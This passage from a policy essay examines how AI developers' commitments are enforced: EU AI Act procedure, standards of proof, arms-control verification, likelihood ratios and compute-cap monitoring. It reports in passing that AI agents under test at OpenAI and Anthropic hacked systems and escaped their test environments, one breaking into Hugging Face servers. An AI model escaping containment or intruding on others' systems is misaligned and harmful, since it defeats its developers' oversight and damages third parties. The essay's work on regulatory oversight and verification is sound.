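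A court may have to settle whether the Act allows the measures. The complaint about the hearing seems less serious, because Article 94 of the Act gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement. Under those rules, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an emergency, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

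The opposite worry is that the process is too slow. The Commission received OpenAI's formal answers about the Hugging Face attack on 24 November, 18 weeks after the company admitted responsibility, and had still not opened proceedings in early December. The Regulation sets no deadline for a final decision. A developer can train and release several models during a case, so a fine might concern a model that nobody uses any more.

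A short reply period saves little time, since doubling the 21 days would add only three weeks to a case that had already lasted months. The Commission could save more time by sending formal requests sooner and setting tight deadlines for simple facts, such as the date of a test. If a model might cause serious harm in the meantime, interim measures are better than rushing the developer's defence. Industry also benefits from these measures, because a regulator that can contain a danger quickly can give the developer longer to reply.

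### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first cases under these rules may concern the hacks that AI agents carried out during tests this summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

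Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but receiving a request is weak evidence that a company is under suspicion. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten developers had received questions on security and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

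KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests. The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether any of them affected European companies, and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had not announced proceedings, preliminary findings or a fine against either company.

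The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act covers these tests. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over a model under test. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* printed the statement in Italian).

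The official's argument is a stretch if it means that escaping puts a model on the market. In EU law, that normally involves supplying a product commercially, and a model that breaks into another company's servers isn't being sold to anyone. The Commission has better arguments available:

- *The model was already on the market.* The exemption covers only work done before that point, so it wouldn't protect later tests of a released model. The release date of each model and the date of each test would settle this.
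- *The developer's risk assessment was poor.* Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development as well as from use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to do this. The best evidence would be the risk assessments that the companies wrote before the tests.
- *The developer was using the model internally.* Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market when its developer puts it into service in its own systems, and the exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover systemic-risk models. This argument fits a model that staff used for everyday work better than one that existed only in a test.

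Both companies could also object to the timing. The incidents happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines took effect, and penalties generally can't apply to earlier conduct. The duties had applied since August 2025, so the Commission could still say that the companies had broken them. A fine would be easier to justify for failures after 2 August, such as leaving a risk assessment uncorrected or giving a misleading answer to the October requests.

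### Answering an accusation about a voluntary pledge

A developer accused of breaking a voluntary pledge has no file to inspect and no guaranteed time to reply. It may first hear of the allegation from a journalist who wants a comment the same afternoon. It also has no duty to answer. A spokesperson can send a two-sentence statement, and nobody can fine the company if the statement is wrong, unless it is misleading enough to break another law.

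Accusers and developers could agree on a simple procedure without waiting for legislation. A fair minimum might be:

1. Before publishing, the accuser sends the developer the exact allegation, the version of the commitment it relies on, and its evidence. It can summarise anything that would expose a source.
2. The developer gets 21 days to reply, as in the EU. If people may be in danger, the accuser can publish at once and add the reply later.
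3. The developer says which facts it accepts, which of the six answers it is giving, and what records support it.
4. An expert whom both sides accept examines any confidential records and publishes the answer to one agreed question, such as whether the test took place before the release.
5. The accuser publishes the developer's reply with the allegation, and corrects or withdraws whatever the reply disproves.

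The expert would be the hardest part to arrange, since a small campaign group may be unable to pay one. The signatories of the White House accord could solve this by jointly funding a standing panel and letting someone outside the industry choose the expert for each case.

If a developer still ignores the whole process, the accuser should say so when it publishes. It shouldn't treat the silence as proof, because companies ignore many letters from campaign groups, including letters that make mistaken claims.

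## Deciding whether the proof is enough

Once the developer has answered, someone has to decide whether the remaining evidence proves a breach, even though it will rarely remove all doubt. Courts, financial auditors and arms-control negotiators accept different amounts of doubt, partly because they are trying to prevent different mistakes.

### What courts require

An American court would normally judge a suit for penalties under California's SB 53 by the usual civil standard, "more likely than not". Many states apply the stricter "clear and convincing" standard to fraud, and criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges mostly refuse to put numbers on these three standards, but lawyers often think of them as just over 50%, about 75% and at least 90%.

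EU courts use a different formula. Competition cases are the closest precedent for fines under the AI Act, and in those cases the European Commission needs precise and consistent evidence to support a firm conviction that the company broke the law. The company gets the benefit of any remaining doubt. The Commission can rely on its evidence as a whole, so no single document has to prove the case.

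The kind of evidence also affects how a company can defend itself. When the Commission infers a cartel only from prices that moved together, the companies can win by offering another plausible explanation, but when it has documents that record the deal, they have to undermine those documents. By analogy, a developer might defeat a case built on satellite images by plausibly explaining what else its chips were doing, but that explanation wouldn't defeat a case built on its own training log.

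The outside estimate that gave an 85% chance of a breach could therefore succeed in California and fail in the EU.

### What auditors promise

An auditor of a company's annual accounts gives *reasonable assurance*, which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The auditor tests the company's controls, inspects records and asks banks to confirm balances, then states that the accounts are fairly presented. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does much less work, mostly questioning staff and looking for odd figures, and states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

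Limited assurance, like a clean report from one of the lower-level AI audits, is weak evidence that the developer hid nothing. Readers can easily mistake it for confirmation that nothing is wrong.

An error is *material* if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the report. If a developer with a 20% cap on capabilities research reports 19%, an error of just over one percentage point could hide a violation. A developer that reports 8% has 12 points to spare, so its auditor can tolerate much larger errors. Materiality is less useful for a promise to run a test before every release, because one missed test breaks the promise.

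When auditors can't get the records, they sensibly qualify their opinion or decline to give one. A developer that hid the logs of one data centre would not get a clean report, but the auditor wouldn't have to accuse it of cheating.

### What arms control asks

Governments that sign an arms treaty want to know whether they would detect a dangerous breach in time to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) points out that no treaty is 100% verifiable. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. The Reagan administration wanted "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations, because it thought that letting the Soviet Union break treaties at will would be politically damaging. In practice,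 the two standards were quite similar.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to AI in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They want reliable warning signs that arrive before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

This test can be more lenient than a court's or much stricter. If a country trained a model with 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP under a cap of 10^26, a court with good logs would find a breach, but a rival government might reasonably ignore the 2% excess. A court could still impose a fine if perfect proof arrived two years late, but that proof would be nearly useless to a government whose rival had spent those two years building a far more capable system.

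How much checking a government demands also depends on how much it thinks the other side wants to cheat. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads contained no verification measures. According to the Congressional Research Service, Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, argued that neither country had an interest in evading the treaty, because both already planned the reductions. Developers have a strong commercial interest in exceeding a compute cap, so that argument does little to justify checking them less.

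### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. According to an article in War on the Rocks, neither came from a technical expert.

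The number of inspections the United States asked for had already fallen a long way. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), it started at 20, from the idea of inspecting 20% of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The formal reduction to seven came in February 1963, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Better seismology may explain some of the change, but probably not all.

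A rough calculation illustrates the two sides' disagreement. If 20 inspections covered 20% of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random and always recognised a test site when they visited one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one of the ten tests |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 7 | 53% |
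| 3 | 27% |

Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious sites, so their chances would have been better than the table shows. But Kennedy couldn't have used even an exact version of the table to decide whether 53% was enough, because that depended on how much harm a few secret tests could do and on what would happen without a treaty. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, concluded that the United States faced more risk without a test ban than with one. Conservative Republicans in the Senate had insisted on an ironclad system.

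A misunderstanding also hindered the talks. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials believed that an American negotiator had offered two to four inspections in private conversations, while he maintained that he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three. The treaty the countries signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

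### How large a breach to look for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had to decide how small a diversion its inspectors should be able to catch. It uses a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

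The IAEA's significant quantity depends on assumptions about the adversary as well as on physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy makes different assumptions and so uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change is politically sensitive.

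The IAEA also considers how long a country would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an agency rule that inspectors may take longer to detect a diversion in a country they have already judged free of undeclared material. A regulator could similarly check a developer less often once it has accounted for all the developer's chips.

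A compute cap raises the same two questions of size and time. At the speed used in earlier examples, 100,000 chips take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. To stop a forbidden run of that size before it finished, a regulator would have to check at least every four weeks. To catch runs half as large, it would have to check every two weeks and pay for about twice as many inspections. A developer with 1.7 million chips could in principle finish the larger run in less than two days. No realistic schedule of visits would catch that in time, so the regulator would need continuous monitoring or have to rely on deterrence.

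### When a small chance of detection is enough

Deterrence can work even if the monitoring would miss most breaches. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other side doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if it does, because the race then resumes. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating and complying are equally attractive when

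$$1.0q + 3.2(1-q) = 2.5$$

which gives q ≈ 0.32. A 32% chance of being caught is therefore enough to deter a country with these payoffs.

If the country cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. A government that couldn't survive a rival's success might want to reduce that figure to 10%, which in this model takes about six times as much monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and deterring a leader who valued victory more than the model assumes would take a greater chance of detection.

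An agreement can also become harder to verify while everyone complies with it. In the example, a country that starts six months behind and cheats on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits two years to cheat, it needs only 5.7 months, because both countries have kept adding chips. Monitoring that is fast enough in the first year may therefore be too slow by the third.

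### Why rivals may accept more doubt

More inspections can strengthen the proof, but they also reveal more secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a workable deal has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that it becomes vulnerable. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", as Burr and Montford recount. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered only large warships, which countries could count by espionage, without inspections.

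The War on the Rocks article considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, inspectors might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training itself, and from the answers they could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres do national-security work. Better AI makes hidden runs easier to detect, but it also makes secrets easier to extract from the compliance data, including data that a rival stored years earlier. Better monitoring could therefore make a country less willing to sign the agreement.

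Rival governments can limit things that are visible from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. They can also agree only to warn each other about large runs, which requires less trust than a cap, or wait for the network taps and zero-knowledge proofs that researchers are still developing. If none of these is good enough, they have to accept more doubt or do without an agreement.

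AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who work on site, question employees and examine the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. The paper is probably right about detection, but this is the kind of access that rivals are most likely to refuse. A domestic regulator could demand it more easily.

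### Adding evidence together

Investigators usually have to combine several imperfect pieces of evidence. The standard method is to start with the odds of a breach before seeing the evidence, then multiply those odds by a *likelihood ratio* for each piece. The ratio is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the developer had broken the commitment than if it hadn't.

Suppose one in ten developers in a similar position breaks its compute cap. The prior odds are then 1 to 9. An outside estimate puts the run over the cap. Estimates that high turn up in 60% of real breaches and 20% of other cases, so the likelihood ratio is 3. An employee also reports that the run exceeded the cap. Employees make such reports in 20% of real breaches and 2% of other cases, a ratio of 10. If the two are independent,

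$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 \times 10 = \frac{30}{9}$$

and odds of 30 to 9 are a probability of about 77%.

Now suppose the analyst based the estimate on a chip count and run length from a news article whose source was the same employee. The estimate then adds no independent evidence, so its ratio of 3 drops out of the calculation. The odds are 10 to 9, and the probability is about 53%.

| Evidence | Odds of a breach | Probability |
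|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The estimate alone | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The witness, plus an estimate that repeats the witness | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| The witness and an independent estimate | 30 to 9 | 77% |
| Both, plus a cloud invoice that is 20 times likelier if the developer complied | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |

Pieces of evidence often overlap only partly. If the analyst took the length of the run from the employee but counted the chips from satellite images, the estimate might get a ratio of 1.5, which gives about 63%. The investigator has to trace every important number to its origin to find out how much the evidence overlaps. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Agreement between a power meter and a whistleblower is much stronger evidence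 than agreement between a whistleblower and an interview with the same person.

The prior odds matter just as much, and people can reasonably disagree about them. The independent estimate and witness would bring the probability to only 23% with prior odds of 1 to 99, but to 97% with even odds. It makes sense to publish the result for several prior odds, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the investigator's initial suspicion. A court would generally not let an accuser argue that this developer probably cheated because many others do.

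This also affects the 85% compute estimate, which did not account for how rarely developers might break their caps. If the estimate was implicitly based on even odds of a violation, starting from odds of 1 to 9 would reduce it to about 39%.

Most allegations have several elements, so an allegation can be unlikely as a whole even when each element is likely. Suppose an accuser has to prove that the run exceeded the cap, that the developer controlled the company that did the training, and that no exception applied. If each is 77% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 46%. A court that considers each element separately could still find for the accuser, but anyone deciding whether to make a public accusation should use the combined probability.

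### Matching the proof to the consequence

How much proof is enough depends on what someone plans to do with it. Let F be the harm of acting against a developer that complied, and M the harm of failing to act against one that didn't. If p is the probability of a breach, acting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a breach would be nine times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, it is worth asking whenever the chance of a breach is above 10%. The threshold for taking action is 90% if acting when there was no breach would be nine times as bad as failing to act when there was one.

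The table applies this to the compute example. The thresholds for fines are rough translations of the legal standards, and the others are suggestions.

| Consequence | Harm if the developer complied | Reasonable threshold | Enough at 53%? | Enough at 77%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A query | Some staff time | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| An inspection | Disruption and some exposure of secrets | 25% | Yes | Yes |
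| A public accusation | Damage to its reputation that a correction may not repair | 60% | No | Yes |
| A fine in California | Money and a formal finding | Just over 50% | Barely | Yes |
| A fine in the EU | The same, with a much higher maximum | About 90% | No | No |
| Release of the other parties from their limits | The agreement may collapse | About 90%, for a breach large enough to matter | No | No |

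A public accusation needs slightly stronger proof than the civil standard because the witness hasn't been cross-examined, as they would be in court. The accuser can also make a weaker accusation. At a 53% probability of a breach, it could fairly publish the evidence and say that the developer should explain it. Before a fine, the developer would also have a chance to reply, which could raise or lower that probability substantially.

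For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some of its chips during the investigation. This would be expensive but temporary, so it should need less proof than a permanent penalty. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, since a party that is never penalized for them could split a serious violation into small ambiguous ones.

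The hardest decision is whether to release the other parties from their commitments, because a mistake either way can be disastrous. If four developers agree to a cap and one secretly breaks it, the other three lose ground while they wait for proof. But if they abandon the cap because of a false alarm, they destroy the agreement themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that agreements that only detect violations may collapse suddenly, because all parties still have large amounts of unrestricted compute and can immediately use it for whatever the agreement prohibited.

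A limited, temporary increase in the cap would be safer. Suppose the cap on capabilities research is 20%, and the evidence suggests that one developer is using 26%. The others could get permission to use up to 26% for three months while an investigator examines the records. If the accusation proves false, they return to 20%. This keeps a compliant developer from falling far behind and gives nobody an excuse for an unlimited race.

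Governments usually keep the final decision for themselves. The 1963 test-ban treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country doesn't have to prove this to anyone. An AI treaty would probably contain a similar clause, so agreed standards of proof would mainly help governments that wanted to stay in.

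### When the developer withholds the records

Sometimes only the developer has the record that would settle the matter. In the compute example, it might be the log that shows whether the run lasted 60 days or 90. If the developer refuses to produce it, the decision-maker could draw an *adverse inference*, which means concluding that the record would have hurt the developer's case. Inferring that the run lasted 90 days would raise the outside estimate's 85% to 93%.

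American courts already draw conclusions from withheld or lost evidence, within limits. If a party disobeys an order to produce evidence, a judge can treat the disputed fact as established. A federal judge can also tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that should have kept them, but only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. Similarly, Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, a refusal to cooperate may count as an indication of a violation.

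The case for shifting the burden of proof to the developer is strong because the developer, unlike an outsider, can settle the matter quickly. Without an adverse inference from missing evidence, a developer that had broken its promise would do best to withhold everything or keep no records. Shifting the burden also gives honest developers a reason to keep good logs before anyone accuses them.

The main objection is that innocent parties also refuse. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Because of this obstruction, inspections never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. A developer might likewise withhold a log to protect a new training method. A rival could also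 exploit the rule by making a weak accusation that forces the developer to either reveal its secrets or damage its reputation.

A likelihood ratio shows how much a developer's refusal to show its logs should raise the suspicion that it broke a compute cap. Suppose 90% of developers that broke the cap would refuse, but so would 60% of those that complied, because they fear leaks. The ratio is 1.5, and a refusal raises a 10% suspicion to 14%. Now suppose the developer can instead show the logs to an independent expert who reports only the start and end dates. If 90% of violators would still refuse but only 5% of compliant developers would, the ratio is 18, and a refusal raises the same 10% suspicion to 67%.

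The burden should therefore shift only when the developer has a safe way to answer. A few other conditions would prevent most abuses:

- The accuser already has some independent evidence, enough to justify at least an inspection.
- The request is for a specific record that the developer had a duty to keep, or that any developer would normally have.
- The developer can explain why the record is missing, and the decision-maker considers whether the explanation is plausible.
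- The inference covers only the fact that the record would have shown. A missing start date can support a conclusion about the length of a run, but not about whether the developer skipped a safety test.

Even then, it is usually better to shift only the duty to produce evidence to the developer. If the developer produces a credible log, the accuser should still have to prove the breach. A developer that has to prove its innocence could lose because of an accidental gap in its records, especially if the accusation doesn't specify what it trained, where or when.

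The inference from a refusal should also carry less weight as the consequences become more serious. A refusal is a good reason to order an inspection or to deny the developer a certificate of compliance, and it can add to other evidence for a fine. On its own, it shouldn't release every other party from an agreement, because the developer may be refusing to open a log to protect a valuable secret rather than to hide a forbidden model.
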